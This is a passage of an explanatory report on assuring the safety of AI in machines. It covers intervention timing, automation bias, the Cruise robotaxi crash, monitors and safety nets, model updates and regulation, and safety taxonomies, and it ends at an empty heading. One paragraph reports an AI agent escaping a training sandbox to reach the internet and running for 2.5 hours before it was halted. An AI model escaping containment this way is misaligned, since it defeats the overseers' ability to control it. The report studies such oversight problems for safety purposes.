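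The third meaning concerns intervention from outside. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), also known as TS 8200, takes its definition from ISO/IEC 22989. An AI system is controllable if a controller, meaning an authorised person or another external agent, can intervene in its functioning. This requires two things:

- The system can show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act on it.
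- The system can accept the controller's instructions and carry them out, which changes its state.

A system is "out of control" if it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or execute instructions, for example because a cable has broken. ISO/IEC describes controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

| Product | Can its inputs bring it to any state? | Can people avoid harm after a fault? | Can an outside agent intervene? |
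|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car with no remote link or stop button | Yes, on open ground | No driver, so C3 | No |
| Car radio stuck at full volume | No | Yes, C0 | No |
| Blade with an emergency stop button | No, the button can only stop it | Not if they are already within reach | Yes |

Safety assurance depends mainly on the last two meanings. The emergency stop is valuable because it stops the blade, and it does not need to be able to bring the blade to every other possible state.

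### A time budget for intervention

Someone who intervenes has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The machine then needs time to reach a safe state, if it has one. All this has to fit into the time before harm occurs:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(stop) ≤ t(available)

Suppose a transport vehicle crosses the workshop at 1.5 metres a second, and its brakes slow it by 1.5 metres a second every second. An automatic system starts braking 0.3 seconds after an obstacle appears, and a person watching the vehicle starts after 2 seconds.

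| Who intervenes | Travelled before braking | Travelled while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop after 0.3 s | 0.45 m | 0.75 m | 1.2 m |
| Person after 2 s | 3 m | 0.75 m | 3.75 m |

If a worker steps out 2 metres ahead, the automatic system stops the vehicle 0.8 metres short of them. A human supervisor would intervene too late. The vehicle would cover the 2 metres in 1.3 seconds and hit the worker at full speed. The factory could give the supervisor enough time to intervene by slowing the vehicle to about 0.87 metres a second.

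A human supervisor would also need a larger danger zone, reaching 4.8 metres from the blade instead of 2.1, because their reaction time is 2 seconds instead of 0.3. Rueß and Burton point out that traditional safety engineering ultimately relies on a responsible human as the fallback, but that this is impossible for a car's emergency brake, which has to react faster than people can.

The budget also applies to software. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, as of November 2026 the company can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This excludes the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do. Two months earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent had reached the internet from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and had run for 2.5 hours. An agent that takes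 one action a second would take up to 35 actions after a halt decision, but 9,000 in 2.5 hours. If most of the delay comes before the decision, a faster stop mechanism helps little.

### How well people supervise automation

Someone who has been watching a machine that nearly always works will probably need more than two seconds to take control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control of an automated car when prompted, without an emergency. Drivers who had been monitoring the car took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6. The median rose to 6.1 seconds when they had been reading a magazine. People react faster under pressure, so these times overestimate how long drivers would take in an emergency. But the spread matters more than the median, and a product that allows 5 seconds for a handover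 would give many users too little time.

A driver can look straight at a hazard and still fail to intervene in time. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car in front then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed into the object with their eyes on it, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. These drivers noticed the object but did not realize in time that they had to act.

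Over-reliance appears in other tasks too. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable and some without one. When the aid failed to alert its users to an event, they were more likely to miss it than people who had no aid. Some users also followed the aid's wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

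None of these experiments involved industrial machines, but a supervisor of the blade would have even less practice at intervening. At its permitted miss rate, the detector would make a dangerous error about once in 114 years, so a supervisor could watch it for a whole career without seeing one. A detector that missed people often enough to keep the supervisor alert would be far too dangerous to use.

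ISO/IEC distinguishes between transferring control and applying it. A transfer only hands over the control points, such as a switch or a steering wheel, and the new controller may still do nothing. A manufacturer can avoid depending on a quick reaction by making the safe action the default. With a hold-to-run button, for example, the blade turns only while the operator holds the button down. Such a button works better for a short setting-up task than for a full shift of cutting panels. People are also well suited to slower decisions, such as whether the zone is clear before the blade restarts.

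### When the planned fallback does harm

An intervention also fails if it puts the machine in the wrong state. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over out of traffic, as it was designed to, dragging her about 6 metres.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

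| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h, and its software classifies the collision as a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again, with the pedestrian underneath. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that it is already pulling over. |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip, caused by the pedestrian's legs, triggers a gradual stop. |
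| 8.8 | The taxi stops for the last time. |

The taxi stood still for only 0.05 seconds, so the remote staff could not intervene before it moved again. When they connected, most of the time available to intervene had already passed. Without the wheel slip, the taxi might have dragged the woman up to 30 metres. Koopman argues that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging. The timings support this, since a driver who reacted 2 seconds after the impact would have braked less than 0.2 seconds after the taxi began to move again.

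The investigators found no hardware or software failure. The car pulled over by design, to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that, despite its name, this only means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Stranded Cruise taxis had previously drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic, which may explain why the designers preferred pulling over to staying put. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if it blocks the road.

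Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because, after some collisions, the car could try to pull over when it should have stayed where it was, according to the company's description quoted in the recall record of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

ISO/IEC requires more than a stable stop. A safe state must not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and uncertain states count as unsafe. A taxi that has just hit something, and whose software has lost track of a nearby pedestrian, is in an uncertain state whether it moves or not. Standing still was the better choice because it gave people time to find her.

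The blade could have a similar fault. Suppose the controller stops it when someone enters the zone, then retracts it to a parking position so that workers can clear the table. If a fitter's hand is between the blade and that position, the retraction will injure the fitter even though the detector and the brake both worked. The manufacturer could leave the blade where it stops until someone checks the table and presses a button. Other products may not be able to stop safely. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, so its fallback needs to work for much longer than a brake does.

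### A monitor and a simpler channel

If people are too slow to intervene, another device can. In a common design, often called a Simplex architecture, a complex channel does the normal work, a simple channel can bring the machine to a safe state, and a monitor switches from one to the other. An assessor has to verify the monitor, the switch and the simple channel, but can assume the complex channel may fail at any time.

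The monitor has to switch while the simple channel can still prevent harm. Suppose a learned planner steers the transport vehicle, and a monitor measures the distance d to the nearest object every 0.1 seconds. The planner can stay in control as long as

d ≥ v(r + T) + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, r is the braking delay, T is the time between measurements and a is the deceleration. With the figures used above, the limit is 1.5 × 0.4 + 0.75, or 1.35 metres. This limit applies to a stationary object. A person walking towards the vehicle at 1.6 metres a second covers another 2.24 metres in the 1.4 seconds before the vehicle stops, which raises the limit to about 3.6 metres.

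With such a wide limit, the vehicle would keep stopping in a busy workshop. More generally, replacing an AI with a traditional system at a safety threshold works for more kinds of AI than most methods from control theory, but limits what the AI can do (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025, *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*). A predictive safety filter is less restrictive. It uses a mathematical model of the machine to simulate what would happen after each proposed action, and allows the action if the machine could still reach a safe state. The filter depends on the accuracy of that model and needs data on where people are.

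The blade's detector is harder to monitor than the vehicle's planner because a simple device can measure a distance but cannot tell whether an image contains a person. A monitor can still check that new images arrive on time, that the light level is within the permitted range, and that the lens is not covered. These checks would catch a frozen camera, but they would not catch the detector reporting with high confidence that no one is present when a fitter is kneeling in view.

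A second sensor of a different type could catch some of those misses. Suppose the camera's model misses one entry in a thousand and a heat sensor misses one in ten thousand. If the misses are independent, both fail together once in ten million entries, which just meets the SIL 2 limit. But if one in a hundred of the model's misses has a cause that also makes the heat sensor miss, such as a pallet that hides the fitter from both, both fail together once in 100,000 entries, a hundred times the limit. The manufacturer therefore has to look for shared causes and can't just multiply the two rates.

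The mechanism that stops the machine can fail too. Designers therefore often let the blade run only while the controller receives a regular "clear" signal, so that a cut cable stops the blade. OpenAI describes the same principle for its research models, whose output stops if the central stopping system goes down.

### Safety nets for neural networks

Sometimes engineers can find every error of a network before anyone uses it. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the *Reluplex* tests replaced a table that gives the right advice for every point on a grid of inputs, but networks like these get some points wrong. A safety net corrects the errors in four steps:

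1. Run the trained network on every grid point.
2. Compare each answer with the original table, and store the points where they differ, with the right advice, in a smaller correction table.
3. In flight, round the measured inputs to the nearest grid point.
4. If that point is in the correction table, use the advice stored there. Otherwise, use the network's answer.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified versions of the collision-avoidance system. One recommends turns and the other recommends climbs and descents.

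| Advice | Grid points | Network right | Corrections needed | Network and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 2.2 million | 99.65% | About 7,500 | 4.8 MiB |
| Climbs and descents | 36.5 million | 97.77% | About 810,000 | 223 MiB |

An uncompressed table would need at least 4 GiB of memory, about eight times as much as a current flight management computer has. A less accurate network would make the correction table larger, but the two together would still match the original at every grid point. Developers can therefore trade the network's accuracy against memory without giving up this guarantee.

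The guarantee does not cover inputs between grid points. In the version that recommends turns, 41 values cover the full circle of directions to the other aircraft, or about one every 9 degrees. If the other aircraft is at 13 degrees, this version uses the advice for the nearest value, whereas the original system interpolates between neighbouring points. Christensen and colleagues leave continuous inputs to future work. An earlier safety net came with a proof of agreement over continuous regions, but only for a much smaller part of the problem.

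The simplified systems are also far smaller than the real ones. The simplified turning system fixes the speed of both aircraft, while the full standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. At a similar grid spacing, each part of the full turning system would have about 1.2 billion points instead of 54,000. The safety net also copies any mistakes in the original table, because that table is its only definition of correct advice.

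No such table exists for the blade's detector, because a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels can take about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁸ different forms. Nobody could run the network on all of them or label whether each one contains a person. A safety net could help only with a later step that has few inputs, such as choosing the vehicle's speed from its load and the distance to the nearest object.

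## Changeability: does the assessed product stay the same?

The correction table in a safety net lists the errors of one network. If developers retrain that network, it will go wrong at other grid points, and the old table won't correct those errors. Much of the evidence about a trained model likewise holds for only one version. *Study on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Product Safety* (2021), which the consultancy CSES wrote for the UK's product safety office, calls changeability "mutability". CSES found it unclear how the law covered products that change after sale, or products that become unsafe because nobody updates them, though it found little evidence of actual harm from AI in consumer products.

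### Which evidence survives a change

The detector's behaviour can change if it learns on the machine, the manufacturer sends an update, or the workshop changes. A product can also change if a supplier replaces a model inside it.

| What happens | What is different afterwards | Do earlier test results still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns in use | The parameters, separately on each machine | No, they apply to a model that no machine still runs |
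| The manufacturer sends an update | The parameters, on every machine from a known date | Only to the old version, so testers have to repeat them |
| The workshop changes around a fixed model | The images | Only to the old conditions |
| A supplier replaces an underlying model | A part that the manufacturer did not build | No, and the manufacturer may not know |

Some evidence remains valid in every case. For example, the blade still takes half a second to stop after a model update. But miss rates, proofs of local robustness and the threshold calculated from 999 recorded entries all depend on the model's exact parameters. The manufacturer can test the new version on stored images in a few hours, although those images become less informative each time developers use them to choose between candidate updates.

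Behaviour can also change when nobody has touched the model. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a personnel department that lowers the shortlist cut-off in its recruitment software, using a setting that the vendor provides. In the workshop, a supervisor might raise the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 to reduce false stops. The network would still be the one the assessor examined, but the blade would no longer stop for a person whose detection score was 0.55.

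### Learning from the operator's corrections

Suppose the operator presses a "nobody there" button after each false stop, and the model adjusts its parameters to give similar images lower scores. When the detector misses someone, the blade doesn't stop, so the operator has nothing to correct. With 20 false stops a shift, the model receives 5,000 corrections in 250 shifts, all of which lower scores. Many false stops involve stacked pallets, which look rather like a fitter kneeling behind a pallet.

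Two machines that left the factory with the same model would also become different, because one would learn from a workshop with coats on hooks and the other from a workshop with stacked pallets. After a year, an assessor would have a different detector to examine in each machine.

*Legal framework for making available autonomous and AI systems* (2021), from Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA), explains why products that keep learning in use don't fit product safety law. The manufacturer assesses the risk when the product enters service, so the assessment doesn't cover what the product learns later.

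### Equal accuracy, different misses

An update seems easier to judge, because testers can compare the two versions on the same images. Suppose they replay 10,000 recorded entries and each version misses 100 people, or 1%. If both versions miss the same 100 people, they agree on every entry. If they have no misses in common, they disagree on 200 entries, or 2%, and the new version misses 100 people whom the old one detected. With k misses in common, they disagree on 200 − 2k entries, and 100 − k people are newly missed.

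The new misses matter because the factory has arranged its other precautions around the old ones. Suppose 80 of the old version's 100 misses were kneeling fitters, so the factory made fitters lock off the power before kneeling at the machine. The remaining 20 people missed had no other protection. The manufacturer then retrains the model on more kneeling people. The new version misses only 10 kneeling fitters, but it also misses 90 people carrying panels, whom the lock-off rule does not protect. The miss rate is still 1%, but the number of unprotected misses has risen from 20 to 90.

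In image classification research, a negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) showed in *Positive-Congruent Training* that negative flips occur even when the new model is more accurate overall. They reduced the number of flips by training the new model to agree with the old one, giving extra weight to images the old model had classified correctly.

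Language models can change in ways that an accuracy score does not show. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March version correctly judged whether a number was prime 84% of the time and the June version 51%, on a set in which half the numbers were prime. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, apparently largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A programmer would easily delete these marks, but software that runs the code automatically would fail.

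Model improvements can also cause problems. GPT-6 Astra's lower hallucination rate comes mostly from declining to answer more often. A repair assistant that switched to this model would give technicians fewer wrong instructions, but it would no longer answer questions about some fault codes it used to cover, and the factory would need enough staff to take the technicians' calls.

For the blade, frequent updates also limit how much operating evidence can accumulate. The three million failure-free hours that would support the SIL 2 target amount to 30 million entries without a miss, but a hundred machines with ten entries an hour each produce only about 2.2 million entries in three months. If the manufacturer updates the model every quarter and restarts the count each time, even a perfect record supports a claim of no more than one miss in about 730,000 entries. The manufacturer could argue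 that some evidence carries over between versions, but would have to justify this for each update.

### Changes that start with a supplier

Suppose the repair assistant sends each fault code to a model on a supplier's servers. The manufacturer can ask for a fixed version and for notice of any replacement. The manufacturer can also retest every fault code. If there are 400 codes and each is run five times to allow for random variation, a technician must mark 2,000 instructions, which takes about 33 hours at a minute each.

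An update to one system can also disrupt another that nobody has changed. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's program to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and another vendor's program to monitor patients on the ward afterwards. The ward program uses tighter alarm thresholds for patients whom the first program rated as high-risk. The first vendor then recalibrates its program on newer patient data, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. If the ward program treats scores above 0.10 as high-risk, a patient whose score drops from 0.12 to 0.08 now gets looser alarm thresholds, despite being just as ill. The ward program was tested with the old scores. Schnurr points out that neither program may have undergone a substantial modification in the legal sense, even though the risk from the combination has changed.

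### Should a safety function learn in use?

In 2021, Germany's accident insurers required manufacturers to design continuously learning systems so that these cannot make safety-critical decisions, according to *Smart but Safe* by Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer. There are strong reasons to apply this requirement to the blade. An assessor cannot test parameters that do not exist yet, the operator's corrections push the scores in one direction, and a harmful change could take effect overnight without review.

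The rule still leaves some room for learning. Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer list several ways to meet it, including fixed limits on what the learning part may do and a separate layer that checks its decisions. The blade's manufacturer could run a frozen model and a learning model side by side, and stop the blade if either detects a person. Together they would detect everyone the frozen model would detect alone. But the learning model could only add stops, while most factory operators would want it to prevent false stops.

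The main objection to a ban is that a frozen model also becomes less safe. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, write that changes in patients, clinical practice and measurement conditions gradually make a fixed model less accurate, and that an adaptive model can compensate. This decline, known as drift, is easy to overlook. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI after sale, notes that the US database of adverse events cannot capture it, because a gradual loss of performance is not a reportable event. If new workwear and an ageing lens doubled the blade detector's miss rate every year, a detector that began at half its permitted rate would reach the limit after one year and sixteen times the limit after five.

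This is a good argument for changing the model, but a weaker one for letting it learn in use. The manufacturer can collect images from the workshop, retrain the model at its own site, compare the versions group by group and release the new one on a known date. That takes weeks, which is fast enough to adapt the model to winter coats. Learning in use makes more sense where conditions change faster than anyone can test a new version and a mistake does little harm.

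However, manufacturers make slow, careful updates only if they can afford them. Freyer and colleagues report that medical device makers often sell fixed models because an update may trigger a new conformity assessment, with its paperwork and cost. Lawmakers and regulators have looked for ways to permit some changes without a new assessment.

| Approach | Changes it would allow without a new assessment | What the manufacturer has to do | Status |
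|---|---|---|---|
| Mutable product (Germany) | Intended changes to a product with a precisely defined function | Observe the product throughout its life and react | Proposal from 2021 |
| Predetermined change control plan (US medical devices) | Changes listed in a plan that the regulator has reviewed | Follow the agreed protocol for each change | In use since 2023 |
| Changes fixed in advance (EU AI Act) | Changes documented in the first conformity assessment | Keep within the documented limits | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

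### BAuA's mutable product

BAuA proposed changing the legal definition of a product so that a change to a product would not create a new one, as long as the manufacturer intended the product to be changeable and had defined its function precisely. BAuA defined mutability by combining several dimensions of its taxonomy of AI systems.

In return, the manufacturer would need a "product support concept", which would oblige it to keep the product safe throughout its intended life. Conventional product monitoring mainly involves observing, whereas under BAuA's proposal the manufacturer would have to collect and evaluate information from operation and act on it. In its project summary, BAuA calls both the new definition and this duty essential.

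The proposal would help with the blade's detector by making someone responsible for noticing changes such as new overalls or a yellowing lens. But it has two weaknesses. First, "stop for a person" is not a precisely defined function, because nobody has completely defined "person". Second, if only one miss is permitted in ten million entries, a manufacturer that waited to observe misses would usually learn of the problem from an injury. The manufacturer would have to watch for earlier signs, such as falling scores for people the detector still catches.

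### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally assesses a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Later changes generally need another submission. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get certain changes approved in advance. Under the current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan has three parts, which the blade's manufacturer could write like this if its detector were a medical device:

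- The description of modifications lists the planned changes, such as retraining once a year on images of new workwear.
- The modification protocol sets out how to develop, test and release each change. The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance divides it into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The detector's protocol could require 5,000 new images, labelled by two people, and forbid any increase in misses for kneeling, bending or partly hidden workers.
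- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. Here it would consider whether a model that has learned new overalls might become worse at detecting old ones.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission.

The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, have used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. Before release, the developers also had to show that the new version was not inferior to the old one for each subgroup of patients. A similar check would have revealed that the updated blade detector did worse with people carrying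 panels. However, non-inferiority tests usually allow a small margin, and even a small margin would be far too large for the blade detector.

Few manufacturers have such plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the three parts above and a way of notifying users. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 16.7% (28 of 168 devices). If those 168 were all among the 794, only 15 of the other 626 devices had a plan, so the two studies may have counted differently. Dabek and colleagues could not identify the barriers to adopting plans.

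Part of the reason may be that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee. Freyer and colleagues consider this a serious limit for innovative devices, and they make the same criticism of a December 2025 EU proposal to bring such plans into European medical device law. For example, the blade's manufacturer can plan for winter coats, but it will need a new assessment if the factory gives its fitters powered exoskeletons.

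### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act instead defines the changes that do require a new assessment. Schnurr describes a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. The law then treats the result as a new system. Under EU guidance on product rules, however, manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

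For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider fixed in advance and documented. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not say how detailed the documentation has to be. That gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly. A manufacturer might write "annual retraining, with a miss rate no higher than before", which would cover the update that raised the number of unprotected misses from 20 to 90. Schnurr suggests that the European Commission publish lists of changes that do and do not count, and criteria such as a significant effect on performance or robustness. The Commission's guidelines were still pending in June 2026.

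The blade's manufacturer may not get this exemption. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, but the list does not include the article that exempts changes fixed in advance.

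Machinery law has its own definition of substantial modification, which applies from January 2027, and separate provisions on "self-evolving behaviour". Roughly, a change is substantial if it creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and so calls for new protective measures. According to Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer, an employer who makes such a change can legally become the manufacturer and must then carry out the conformity assessment. This could happen to a factory that retrained the detector on its own images to get rid of false stops.

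## How taxonomies of safety-relevant properties are built

When a factory retrains the detector to get rid of false stops, the detector may cope worse with dust, and its old test results no longer apply. An assessor could treat these as two problems or as one. A taxonomy settles such questions in advance with a set of defined categories, often with levels in each. Building one takes roughly five steps:

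1. Fix the purpose: who will use the categories, and to decide what.
2. Collect candidates from experts, research, standards and accident reports.
3. Merge candidates that call for the same check, and separate those that don't.
4. Set levels that an assessor can tell apart.
5. Apply the result to real products, and return to an earlier step if something doesn't fit.

The categories in a taxonomy should be distinct, so that two assessors who find the same fault put it in the same category. Together, the categories should cover every fault that matters. Assessors should be able to measure the levels, and products that need different treatment should be classified differently. These aims conflict. For example, adding a category called "unexpected situations" makes any list complete, but nobody can measure it.

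### Three purposes

BAuA's project F 2432, which led to the "mutable product" proposal, built its taxonomy to prepare changes in the law. *Legal framework for the deployment of autonomous and AI systems* (Jürgensohn, Platho et al., 2022) explains that nobody had systematically investigated how AI in industrial machines affects employees' safety, or what legal changes might be needed. The project covered only industrial systems that need a safety assessment. The English abstract of the German report gives five examples of properties that set complex data-driven algorithms apart from conventional software: understandability, predictability, specifiability, robustness and transparency.

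The legal purpose probably also explains why the project combined several dimensions into one legal term, mutability. A statute has to separate the products it covers from those it doesn't, so legislators can make little use of a detailed product profile until someone reduces it to a yes or a no. BAuA also recommended extending the legal term "assemblies of machinery" to highly interconnected systems, and allowing only high-quality data for safety-relevant AI. Neither recommendation concerns a property of the algorithm, so a list of algorithm properties would probably have been too narrow for the lawyers.

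Steimers and Schneider (2022), in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, wanted a list for risk assessment. They work at the occupational safety institute of Germany's accident insurers, and they expect developers to go through each source of risk early, judge how critical it is for the product, and reduce it if necessary. Their list has eight entries:

- fairness
- privacy
- degree of automation and control
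- complexity of the task and its environment
- transparency and explainability
- security
- system hardware
- technological maturity

They group the first three as ethical aspects. The other five affect reliability and robustness and so, in their view, directly affect safety.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report for developers who want to use AI in or around a safety function. It is identical to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It is mainly meant to help developers work out whether existing functional safety standards are enough for a particular use of AI, and what to add if they aren't. It discusses six groups of properties and risk factors, which are the same as those in Steimers and Schneider's list except that fairness and privacy are left out.

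### Collecting candidates

Steimers and Schneider collected their candidates in rounds. They began with current research on machine learning and looked for the problem behind each topic. For example, researchers work on explanations because models are complex, and models are complex because developers use them for complex tasks in complex environments. Next, they went through a survey of quality-assurance measures for AI and checked whether their list already included the problem each measure addresses. Last, they compared the list with requirements from the draft EU AI Act, ISO/IEC and an EU expert group. They then considered the technical sources complete.

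Working back from remedies to problems is a good way to find things that experts forget to mention, but it misses problems for which nobody has proposed a remedy. Interviews, which BAuA's project used alongside the literature, can reveal these problems if an expert has run into them.

Candidate properties also come from older industries. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) takes robustness and predictability from aviation, nuclear power, rail signalling and other fields where failures can kill. It counts a good understanding of failure modes as part of predictability. The paper also covers whether a system's timing and use of computing resources are stable, because nuclear safety systems have to act within tight time limits. Stable timing matters for the blade too, because a detector that normally processes an image in 0.05 seconds but occasionally takes half a second would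 sometimes miss the deadline for the stop signal, even if all its scores were right.

The overlap between two lists of candidate properties gives a rough estimate of how many are still missing. Suppose interviews yield 12 candidates and a literature review yields 10, with 8 on both lists. The review found 8 of the 12 candidates from the interviews, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all candidates, the total is about 15. The two lists together contain 14, so about one is missing.

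This estimate works only if the two lists are independent, and published lists often aren't. The match between TR 5469's six groups and Steimers and Schneider's list is weak evidence that the list is complete, because Steimers and Schneider checked theirs against the ISO/IEC AI committee's work at the time. Long passages of the two documents are also almost word for word the same. Both use the example of a camera system that is rewarded for detecting people, and so follows them around while missing events elsewhere.

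### What to merge and what to keep apart

Dust and glare can share a category because testers assess both by comparing results on clean and disturbed images. Other grouping decisions are harder, and taxonomies differ on them.

One of these choices is whether to make safety itself a category. Steimers and Schneider left it out, although other lists include it, because they regard safety as the result of a reliable and robust system. Poretschkin and colleagues kept it in a safety and security dimension that includes functional safety, which covers injuries that an AI application causes or makes more likely because developers embedded it badly in the product. The blade example is a good reason to keep the category, since someone can still lose a hand if a reliable and robust detector is connected to a slow brake. None of Steimers and Schneider's eight entries clearly covers the brake, because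 their hardware category concerns the computers that train and run the model.

Predictability is missing from the eight as well. Steimers and Schneider treat unexpected behaviour as an effect of complex tasks and environments, and they describe AI systems as fundamentally deterministic unless they keep learning. This fairly describes the blade's frozen network, but not a language model that samples its next words at random. TR 5469 mentions non-predictable behaviour as a problem for testing, not as one of its properties.

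Both documents put learning in use under the degree of automation and control. This makes some sense because people have less control over a system that changes itself, but it merges two questions that need different checks. An assessor measures reaction and braking times to find out whether someone can stop the blade in time, and compares versions to find out whether the model has changed. A detector that does not learn in use and stops the blade without human approval raises only the first question, while a learning system whose every suggestion needs a person's approval raises mainly the second.

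ISO/IEC 25059, a 2023 quality model for AI systems, extends a general model of software quality with characteristics such as robustness, transparency and functional adaptability. It separates some properties too finely, with one entry for user controllability, a user's ability to intervene in time, and another for intervenability, an operator's ability to intervene in time to prevent harm. If the user and the operator of a machine with a blade are the same person with the same stop button, an assessor would run one test and record the result twice.

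Some overlap between categories is unavoidable. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026) describes a framework by Müller and colleagues that relates four qualities of autonomous industrial systems, including adaptability and self-governance, to abilities such as learning, cooperating and reacting. Each ability can support several qualities, and each quality can depend on several abilities. Similarly, a second camera would make the detector more robust to a dirty lens, and disagreement between the two cameras would also help predict when it might fail. The framework suggests analysing qualities separately from the means of achieving them, so the second camera would not be a category.

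### Levels that an assessor can apply

Steimers and Schneider grade several of their sources of risk. Automation has seven levels, taken from ISO/IEC 22989. Hardware ranges from equipment suitable for SIL 4 to newly released equipment with no quantified failure rate. Transparency has four levels, from a system that gives clear and coherent explanations to a black box, about which no information is available.

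The hardware scale is the easiest to apply because it builds on IEC 61508. The transparency scale is harder to apply. A system reaches the second-highest level, "articulable", if it can extract the most relevant features and roughly show how they interact. The blade's engineers can produce a heat map for any image, so one assessor might call the detector articulable. Another might rate it lower because some heat maps hardly change when the network's parameters are replaced with random values.

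Steimers and Schneider give no scale for the complexity of the task and environment, which is the detector's biggest problem. They do show how to reduce it, though. Instead of requiring a robot arm not to reach for a person, engineers can allow it to grip only certain workpieces, which they can specify completely. (The arm could still hit someone standing in its way, so this replaces only one requirement.)

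TR 5469 uses a grid instead of separate scales. One axis is the level of use, from A1 to D. The examples in this table apply the levels to the workshop.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make automated decisions | The detector that stops the blade |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make automated decisions | A model that reports a dirty lens |
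| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that generates the controller's stopping logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that helps design the dirty-lens report |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model that routes pallet trucks, and so affects how often people enter the zone |
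| D | Outside the safety function and separated so well that it has no effect | A model on another computer that counts finished panels |

The other axis is the class of technology. In class I, developers can build and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can find further methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In class III, no known methods achieve it. One component can contain parts in different classes. For example, the software libraries used to run a neural network can be class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

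TR 5469's table assigns one of three treatments to each of the 18 combinations of six levels and three classes. In eight combinations (all those with class I or level D), developers can use the risk reduction concepts of existing standards. In five (class II at levels A1 to C), they need an "appropriate set of requirements", which they have to work out for each level of use. For the other five (class III at levels A1 to C), no solution was known when ISO/IEC published the report.

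The grid is easy to use except in the middle, where the blade's detector belongs. Whether a network is class II or class III depends on how much risk reduction the product needs. Suppose the best available methods can show that a detector misses fewer than one person in a thousand. That might be enough for a function with a modest target, and the detector would be class II. The same network would be class III for the blade, where at most one miss in ten million entries is allowed. The two axes are therefore less separate than they look. A network can also move from class III to class II without changing, if someone invents a better method of assessing it.

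TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is supposed to set requirements, with further parts for guidance and examples. Until the next edition of IEC 61508 brings TS 22440 into use for class II, a manufacturer with a class II detector has to justify its own set of requirements.

### Checking a list against fatal accidents

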